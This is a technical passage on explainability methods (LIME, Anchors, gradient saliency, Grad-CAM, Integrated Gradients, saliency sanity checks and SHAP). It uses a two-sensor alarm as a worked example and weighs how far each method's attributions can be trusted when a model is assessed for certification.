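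The default software divides the range of each feature into p bins that hold equal shares of the data, normally four. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value inside that bin. The interpretable feature is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the original input and 0 if it doesn't. When the kernel is wide, the coefficient of feature j converges to

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average score when feature j stays in its bin − average score overall).

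The on-off version of the alarm has p = 2, since each sensor has only two values. The average score is 1 when x₁ is on and 0.75 overall, so the formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5, as before. With the default four bins and uniformly spread readings, the corresponding averages are 0.990 and 0.833, and each coefficient is 0.21. LIME can therefore assign a sensor 0.5, 0.21 or 0 for the same input to the same model. All three values are calculated correctly, but they compare the reading of 1 with a reading of 0, a typical reading and a slightly lower reading, respectively. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell which comparison it reflects.

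Some of the theory on LIME is reassuring. If the black box is linear, then apart from sampling noise, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of 0. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models the coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

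Other results are more worrying, even for very simple models. In *Explaining the Explainer*, the black box is 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. The two active features matter equally, but at a kernel width of 1 their coefficients in the explanation are about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ shrinks to about 0, so the feature disappears from the explanation. The default software weights samples differently, and for linear models its kernel width has no such effect, but the number of bins does. In one experiment with a ten-feature linear model, going from four bins to five moved every coefficient to nearly 0, because the input then lay in the middle bin and the bins on either side cancelled out. For a non-linear model of wine data, varying the kernel width changed the sign of a coefficient, and so whether the feature seemed to raise or lower the output.

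Binning also limits what LIME can show about the decision boundary, because LIME gives all inputs in the same bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. With four equal bins on each sensor, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.45) fall in the same bins, so an operator would get the same explanation for both, even though the alarm is silent at the first input and sounds at the second.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, which avoids the region where coefficients vanish, and they consider the default width satisfactory. But the formula above shows that a wide kernel weights all samples almost equally, regardless of their distance from the input, so the explanation is no longer very local.

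LIME's software samples each feature independently, even when the features are strongly correlated in the data. If an aircraft's two sensors normally agree, many of the samples will contain disagreements that rarely occur in flight. The surrogate then partly describes the model's behaviour outside its declared operating conditions. A dishonest supplier could also exploit these unrealistic samples. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, cite an attack in which a biased classifier detects LIME's artificial samples and so hides its bias from the explanation.

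### Instability between runs, and the repairs

LIME uses random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on breast cancer data with 30 features and explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 samples and listing the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. An assessor who repeats an applicant's analysis and gets a different list cannot tell whether the applicant made a mistake.

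Taking more samples helps, but LIME may need a very large number to converge. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number needed, which grows exponentially both with the number of features and as the kernel narrows. One factor in the bound is 2 to the power of 4d for d features, which exceeds a trillion for ten features. Because this is only an upper bound, far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

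Zhou and colleagues propose a fix, S-LIME, that chooses the number of samples as it runs. Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing whichever correlates best with the remaining error. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up that a fresh set of samples would probably give the same order. If it isn't, S-LIME estimates how many samples would be enough, generates them and starts again.

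Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 when both runs select the same features. On the breast cancer case, the average index for the top five features rose from 0.59 with LIME to 0.85 with S-LIME. They then tested S-LIME on a network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly records of 25 measurements, which LIME treats as 600 features. For two patients, the index rose from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. These gains can require much more computation, because S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples per sepsis explanation while ordinary LIME used 1,000. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit this sort of network, even if its explanations are stable.

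S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of samples, because no number of samples can rank two features that matter equally. In the two-sensor alarm, for example, both sensors matter equally, so if LIME may report only one feature, random variation in the samples determines which one it reports.

DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the randomness in LIME by dividing the training data into clusters, finding the cluster nearest to the input and fitting the linear model to the data in that cluster. Over ten runs, the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) was 0 for DLIME and between 9% and 58% for LIME, on one test case from each of three medical datasets. DLIME's distance is zero because the procedure has no random step, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. The method split each dataset into only two clusters, so the "local" data was one of two large groups. DLIME also needs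 the training data, which an assessor with only query access won't have.

BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, keeps the random samples but treats the coefficients as uncertain, so a reader can see how far off each might be. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a counterpart without the prior assumptions that a Bayesian analysis requires. They also discuss OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width that balances stability against closeness of fit, but object that it does not improve stability at a given width.

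Much of the recent work replaces the linear surrogate. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), samples from a ball around the input and fits a curve made of bent segments. It imitated the black box with significantly lower error than LIME across all the datasets and classifiers tested (p < 0.05). *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports higher fidelity than linear LIME on most datasets but slightly lower stability. *ABLE* (2025) keeps a local model but builds it from adversarial pairs, using small changes to an input that alter the black box's decision. This seems promising for certification, because points on either side of a boundary locate it far better than the four corners did for the alarm.

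The neural decision tree paper also reports that linear LIME's stability is close to a perfect 1.0, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the two measured different things. The 2026 paper compares whole lists of coefficients by the angle between them, so the largest coefficients dominate. Zhou and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which counts a swap of two minor features as a full disagreement. The 2026 paper attributes linear LIME's high stability partly to the surrogate being too inflexible to respond to the samples. The alarm example supports this, since sampling only near (1, 1) gives coefficients of 0 every time. The paper also suggests that some variation between runs can help, because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That may suit a researcher exploring a model, but an assessor needs a result that others can reproduce.

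More flexible surrogates are also harder to read. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani et al., 2026) audits explanations of retinal images with an XGBoost surrogate, which combines many decision trees, and reaches an R² of 0.85. Hundreds of trees are not much easier to follow than the original network, so the surrogate fits well but lacks the simplicity that justified using one.

### Anchors

The researchers who created LIME later proposed Anchors. Garreau and von Luxburg note that this method also relies on perturbed examples but produces a simple if-then rule instead of a list of coefficients. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that are nearly sufficient for the model's decision, whatever the values of the other features.

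An anchor's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same decision from the model as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. The user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and the software looks for the rule with the greatest coverage that meets this minimum.

The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. To estimate the precision of a candidate rule, the software draws random inputs that satisfy it and queries the model on each. It spends most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, then tries to extend the few most promising. It accepts a rule once the samples show, at a chosen confidence level, that the rule's precision is above the minimum.

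For the two-sensor alarm at (1, 1), one anchor is "x₁ ≥ 0.8". If the first reading is at least 0.8, the alarm sounds whatever the second reading is, so the precision is 1. The rule covers 20% of uniformly drawn inputs. Unlike LIME's coefficients, it specifies a definite decision and the inputs to which that decision applies. However, the alarm sounds for 68% of inputs, and this rule accounts for fewer than a third of them. It also omits x₂, although "x₂ ≥ 0.8" would have been an equally good anchor. A rule with two conditions, "x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.4", also has precision 1 and covers 36%, but the search can find it only if 0.4 is among the candidate cut-points.

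In safety work, the minimum precision has to be chosen carefully. With a minimum of 95%, "x₁ ≥ 0.6" qualifies as an anchor and covers 40% of inputs, twice as many as the exact rule. But it also covers (0.6, 0.1), where the alarm does not sound, so a reader who took the rule literally would wrongly expect an alarm there.

Testing gives a rule only statistical support, even if the rule never fails. If 300 random inputs satisfy the rule's conditions and all of them trigger the alarm, an assessor can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of the inputs the rule covers, provided the random inputs resemble those in service. Ruling out exceptions altogether requires a proof, which is short for this alarm. Because x₂ is never negative, the sum is at least 0.8 whenever x₁ is.

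## Attribution by gradients

LIME estimates a model's slope from sampled scores. If the model is a neural network and the supplier gives access to its gradients, an engineer can calculate the slope directly. The gradient of a score S at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂, …, each of which is the rate at which S changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Training software already computes derivatives by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to the input, so one backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel of an image.

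Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these derivatives to draw saliency maps. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image x₀ its score is roughly

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀),

where w is the gradient at x₀. The saliency map shows the size of each element of w, taking the largest of the three colour channels for a colour image. Bright pixels are those where the smallest change has the largest effect on the score. Because the map drops the sign, a bright pixel could be evidence for the class or against it.

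### Where the gradient vanishes

At (1, 1), the hidden unit of the two-sensor alarm outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if either reading changes slightly, so the gradient is (0, 0). This correctly describes the effect of small changes, but someone who read the gradient as a list of importances would conclude that neither sensor contributed to the alarm. The gradient also fails to expose the faulty alarm that ignores x₂, at least in software that follows the usual convention of setting a ReLU's slope at its corner to 0. A LIME surrogate fitted only to samples near (1, 1) fails to expose it too.

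*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this problem, known as saturation, with a network that behaves like the alarm's score. The paper points out that switching off one input at a time doesn't help, because the other input keeps the score at 1.

Large networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled 30 random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the score GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave its top class. The score flattened out for all 30, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the score for "reflex camera" rose from 0.994 to 0.997. An assessor who trusted the gradients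 would have wrongly suspected the network of relying on the background.

One hypothesis is that gradients shrink once training has moved an input far from the decision boundary. If so, plain saliency maps are least informative about the network's most confident decisions.

### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

One common adjustment multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

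*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model without a constant term, the products add up to the score exactly. The alarm is linear below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so at (0.3, 0.3) the products are 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to its score of 0.6. At (1, 1), where the alarm is saturated, the gradient is zero, so both products are 0 too.

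The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the sensors reported values from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and an engineer adjusted the alarm to match, the attributions for the same physical situation would change from (0.3, 0.3) to (1.3, 1.3), although every decision would stay the same. In images that encode black as 0, black pixels always get an attribution of 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the map would therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly.

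SmoothGrad is their remedy for a different problem. Raw saliency maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues think this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved a photograph by an amount no human could see, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. Their method adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

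M(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + noise.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* suggests noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input's range, and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. For the alarm at (1, 1), even 20% noise almost never pushes the readings below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the average gradient is about 0.0002 for each sensor. SmoothGrad makes a noisy gradient easier to read, but its samples don't spread far enough to get outside a wide flat region.

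Smilkov and colleagues had no true maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This criterion is awkward for an assessor because a faithful map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow should highlight the snow, and would therefore score badly.

### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks build up feature maps, grids of activations that record where in the image the network has found some pattern. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, where the patterns are more like parts of objects than edges. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each feature map Aₖ a weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in the map:

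αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).

They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The last step of Grad-CAM is a ReLU, which keeps only regions that raise the score for the chosen class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when the user asks about "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

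A Grad-CAM map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for two common networks, and software then stretches it over the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map shows where a cat is but not why the network chose "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiply it by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. They call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

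Discarding negative values can erase the explanation. The alarm's hidden unit lowers the score, so the derivative of the score with respect to that unit is −1. Guided backpropagation discards this value and returns (0, 0) for every input, including (0.3, 0.3), where the true gradient is (1, 1). Grad-CAM needs feature maps, which the alarm lacks, but if the hidden unit is treated as a one-cell map, Grad-CAM also returns 0 everywhere.

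### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat region by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line to the actual input x and collects the gradients on the way. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where F is the model's score and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature i along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that feature travels.

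The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds because, by the chain rule, the score changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ as t increases, and adding up that rate along the whole path gives the total change.

For the alarm at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), both readings equal t along the path. Each derivative is 1 until the readings reach 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.5 for each sensor. The attributions, (0.5, 0.5), add up to 1, the full rise in the score. With (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, the score is already at its cap where the path begins, so every derivative along the path is 0 and the attributions are (0, 0).

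| Method, at (1, 1) | Result | What it is true of |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | A small change in either reading leaves the score at 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | As both readings rise together from 0 to 1, the score rises by 1, and each sensor accounts for half |
| Integrated Gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | As both readings rise together from 0.5 to 1, the score doesn't change |
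| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.17) | As x₁ rises from 0 and x₂ from 0.5, the score rises by 0.5, and x₁ accounts for two thirds |

All of these results are correct, and the baseline (0, 0) exposes the faulty alarm, which gets (1, 0). But the last row should worry an assessor, because it shows that an applicant can make one sensor look twice as important as the other by choosing the baseline, even though the two play identical roles in the alarm. As with LIME's coefficients, the numbers mean little if the assessor doesn't know the baseline.

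Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for object recognition. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because a slightly altered photograph of something else could also score zero, and its features would then distort the attributions. With a black baseline, however, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is 0 for any pixel that is already black, so Integrated Gradients would give such pixels no credit even if a night-time pedestrian detector relied on dark clothing. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against, and in some cases using several references. For a warning system, a typical reading in normal operation might be a more natural baseline than zero.

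Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k from 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. On the alarm, 20 steps give 0.45 for each sensor, a total of 0.90, which fails the check. With 50 steps the total is 0.96. An assessor can repeat this check with two queries, one at the input and one at the baseline, without recomputing any gradients. The check tests the arithmetic but not whether the baseline was sensible.

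Integrated Gradients also depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions. This matters when engineers rewrite a network for aircraft hardware. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT is faster because it carries differences from a reference back through the network in a single pass. On the alarm, it also gives (0.5, 0.5) from a reference of (0, 0). However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

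Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients, argued that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy the original axioms. An applicant who cites the axioms has justified a way of dividing up the score, but still has to justify the baseline.

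Researchers have used the method to find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a chemistry network and saw that several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. A flaw in the architecture had prevented the network from combining atom and bond information properly. In a network that classifies questions, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In both cases, someone had to notice that the attributions looked odd.

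### The sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether such maps depend on the model at all. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may take it as proof that the network relied on the bird.

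"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the saliency maps before and after. The paper did this cumulatively, from the output layer down until every layer was random, and also one layer at a time, with the other layers left as trained. It used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A map that stays the same when all the learned weights are gone can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

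The second test instead used new networks, trained on digit and clothing images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels doesn't explain the relationship between images and labels.

| Method | After randomising weights | After randomising labels |
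|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remains, but the signs become random | Outline remains, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM passed their randomisation tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the alarm example, guided backpropagation fails because it returns (0, 0) whatever weights the hidden unit gives to x₁ and x₂, so randomising those weights does not change the attribution.

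The result for Integrated Gradients is harder to judge. On Inception, the signed rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the signed values did depend on the weights. But people often view these maps without signs, and the bird was still visible in that form after several blocks of the network had been randomised. This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Multiplying pure noise by a bright digit on a black background, for example, produces a noisy picture of the digit. An assessor should therefore ask for the signed values as well as the picture.

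### Disputes over the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of task had biased the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the map for a random network and the correct map for a trained one may both highlight it. The maps would then be similar because of the picture, not because of a defect in the method.

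They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they pasted together two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. A random network's map covered both photographs. After training, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. They concluded that guided backpropagation can pass a properly designed test, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

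Their evidence consists mostly of example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned against, but the argument about the digits is sound. That argument does not make guided backpropagation safe for certification. An assessor cares whether a map depends on the model for the applicant's own task, and Yona and Greenfeld show that this can vary from task to task. A pass on ImageNet is therefore a poor substitute for running the test on the applicant's own network and images. The version of the test with random weights is easy to run because it requires no training.

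Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports its results for a new image classifier. But recent papers draw weaker conclusions from a pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges that randomising from the top layer down has important shortcomings and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

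The verdict can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a medical-image network's built-in explanation maps before and after randomising all its parameters. Their cosine similarity, which compares the maps as lists of numbers, was 0.963, which appeared to be a clear failure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps with no negative values score high on cosine similarity almost regardless of what they highlight. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar disagreement between measures for LIME and Kernel SHAP. The ranking of pixels changed, but the edge patterns in the maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 because the superpixels come from the image, not the network.

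SmoothGrad's standing has also become less certain. Adebayo and colleagues saw its maps change substantially when they randomised the labels. *FedXCrop* (2026), which tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 apple images, randomised the weights instead. Once the final classifying layer was random, the correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after the randomisation reached earlier layers. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because its maps depend heavily on low-level image structure. Forty images are a small sample, but an applicant could produce this kind of result for a particular model in an afternoon.

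### What a heat map leaves out

If a map passes every check and highlights the grass behind a cow, the assessor learns that the score is sensitive to that region, but not whether the network responds to the colour of the grass, its texture or the horizon at its edge. Each possibility needs a different test, because the network may fail on a dry brown field if it relies on colour, or on snow if it relies on texture. The assessor can use the map to decide which photographs to try, but not to tell which explanation is correct.

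A heat map also leaves out how the features work together. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses. For example, at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for the original alarm, for one that scores the average of the readings, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and for one that scores their product, x₁ × x₂. But if only the first sensor detects a danger, so that the input is (1, 0), the original alarm scores 1 and sounds, while the averaging alarm scores 0.5 and the multiplying alarm scores 0, so both stay silent.

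The attributions also do not show where the decision changes, because every gradient method here explains the score without using the threshold. If a supplier raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, the alarm would no longer sound at (0.45, 0.45), but every number in this section would stay the same. The gradient is (1, 1) on both sides of the decision boundary and changes only where the score reaches its cap, at x₁ + x₂ = 1.

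## Attribution by Shapley values

Integrated Gradients divides a score among the features by following one path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values average each feature's effect on the score over every order in which the features could be added. Estimating them requires only the model's scores, so an assessor can do it without access to gradients.

The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn together. A game has a set of players and a characteristic function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that each coalition S, or group of players, would earn without the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that the players join one at a time, that each receive the amount by which the payoff rises on arrival, and that these amounts be averaged over all possible orders. For player i in a game with M players, the result is

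φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Two players can arrive in only two orders, so the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

where ∅ is the coalition with nobody in it.

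In an explanation, the players are the input features, the payoff is the model's score, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose what replaces the absent features. Most disputes about Shapley values in machine learning are about this choice.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list four axioms that Shapley values satisfy:

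- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full payoff, less whatever the empty coalition earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if one game's payoffs are the sums of two other games' payoffs, its shares are the sums of their shares.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies all four axioms. The dummy axiom is the most useful to an assessor because it appears to guarantee that a feature the model ignores will get a value of 0, though whether it does depends on what replaces the absent features. The converse does not hold, so a feature with a value of 0 may still affect the model's output.

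### SHAP, Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all describe a score as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form that has three properties. Local accuracy means the constant and the numbers add up to the model's score. Missingness means an absent feature gets 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's number does not fall.

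LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. With equal weights, its surrogate for the two-sensor alarm gives 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 at (1, 1), but the true score is 1.

SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average score over inputs that match the explained input on the features in S. The constant term is the average score over all inputs, and the attributions divide the difference between the explained input's score and that average among the features. Calculating them exactly for M features requires evaluating 2^M coalitions, which is more than a billion for 30 features.

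Kernel SHAP estimates the values by a regression like LIME's, in which the features left switched on form the coalition. It drops LIME's complexity penalty and gives a coalition z′ with k of the M features present the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. When k is 0 or M the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match the score exactly with all the features absent and with all of them present. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all the coalitions returns the Shapley values.

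For the alarm at (1, 1), with absence meaning a reading of 0, the fit has to give 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The best line through both is g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its coefficients are the same as LIME's, but local accuracy only guarantees a match at the input being explained, and the line imitates the alarm even less well elsewhere. It reaches 0.8 only where x₁ + x₂ = 1.6, so using it to predict decisions would miss the alarm on 60% of inputs, compared with 27.5% for the LIME surrogate.

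The full regression takes time proportional to 2^M + M³, so in practice the software samples coalitions. It also averages over replacement values for the absent features, usually taken from background examples. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background examples, one explanation takes 200,000 queries. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, Kernel SHAP still needed fewer queries than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy.

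*midr* (2025), a paper on decomposing black-box models, describes Tree SHAP, a 2018 extension of SHAP, as a model-specific alternative. Tree SHAP works on decision trees and on ensembles such as random forests. To evaluate a coalition, it goes down each tree, following the input's value where a branch depends on a known feature. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and, in the original version, weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It handles all the coalitions in one pass, so its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this comes to about 2.3 million basic steps. The result has no sampling error, but the assessor needs access to the trees themselves.

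Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two simple stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is ½ × 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 1. Thirty people explained this case, and their answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find the division fair, but not that they would understand the model from it. A reader could take two values of +1 to mean that each symptom raises the score, when curing either one would raise it from 2 to 5.

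### The two-sensor alarm and the meaning of absence

The alarm has only four coalitions, so its Shapley values can be worked out by hand. The input is (1, 1) in both columns.

| Known readings | Score if absence means 0 | Score if absence means an average over uniform readings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5/6 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sensor | 0.5 | 1/12, about 0.083 |

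The alarm's score averages 5/6 when both readings are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the score is 1 − h and the hidden unit h averages 1/6 over all possible pairs of readings. Once either reading is known to be 1, the score is 1 whatever the other reading is.

Both columns describe the same model and input, but each sensor gets six times as much credit in one as in the other. The two readings raise the score by 1 compared with silence, but by only 1/6 compared with a random pair of readings, for which the score is already high.

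The faulty alarm that ignores x₂ gets (1, 0) if absence means 0 and (0.5, 0) if absence means an average. The fault is visible in both cases because x₂ gets 0. But x₁ also gets 0.5 in the sound alarm if absence means 0, so an applicant who reports SHAP values should also report the background data.

The coalition scores also contain information that the Shapley values lose. When absence means 0, Shapley values, like Integrated Gradients, cannot distinguish the original alarm at (1, 1) from alarms that average or multiply the readings. The coalition scores with one known reading can. When a model has few features, an assessor could ask for the coalition scores and see whether one sensor is enough to sound the alarm.

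### Interventional and conditional values

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define two common ways to average over absent features when features are correlated. The interventional value keeps the known features fixed and draws the absent ones from their overall distribution, ignoring any relationship with the known ones. The conditional value, which they call observational, draws the absent features only from cases that match the known features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average but approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, so Kernel SHAP's usual output for correlated features is interventional.

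Suppose the two sensors always agree in the data, and their common reading is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The table compares three alarms at (1, 1). The third has a defect that no flight data would reveal. Its score drops to 0 whenever x₂ is more than 0.5 below x₁, but it otherwise behaves like the original.

| Alarm | Interventional values of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values of x₁ and x₂ |
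|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| Ignores x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Drops to 0 when x₂ is far below x₁ | −0.125 and 0.375 | 0.125 and 0.125 |

The conditional Shapley values assign half the effect to x₂, although the alarm never uses it. In the data, x₁ is 1 whenever x₂ is 1, so learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. This increase comes from the correlation between the inputs, and it hides the alarm's failure to use x₂. The dummy axiom still holds because x₂ changes the coalition payoffs, even though it plays no part in the model's calculation.

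Interventional values have a different problem, shown in the third row. They pair x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ drawn from the whole range, so half of the pairs trigger the drop to 0. x₁ therefore seems to lower the score at an input where both readings are high and the alarm is working properly. This negative value reveals a serious hazard if one of the sensors can fail, but if the sensors can't disagree, it describes behaviour that will never occur.

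*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) supports the interventional choice on causal grounds. A person can set a program's inputs one at a time, and setting one does not change the others, even if the things they measure are related in the world. Averaging over the other inputs without conditioning on that input is therefore the right way to determine how it affects the program's output.

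In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. Interventional values suit questions about the model, such as what drives a lender's credit score, while conditional values suit questions about the world, such as which genes are associated with a disease.

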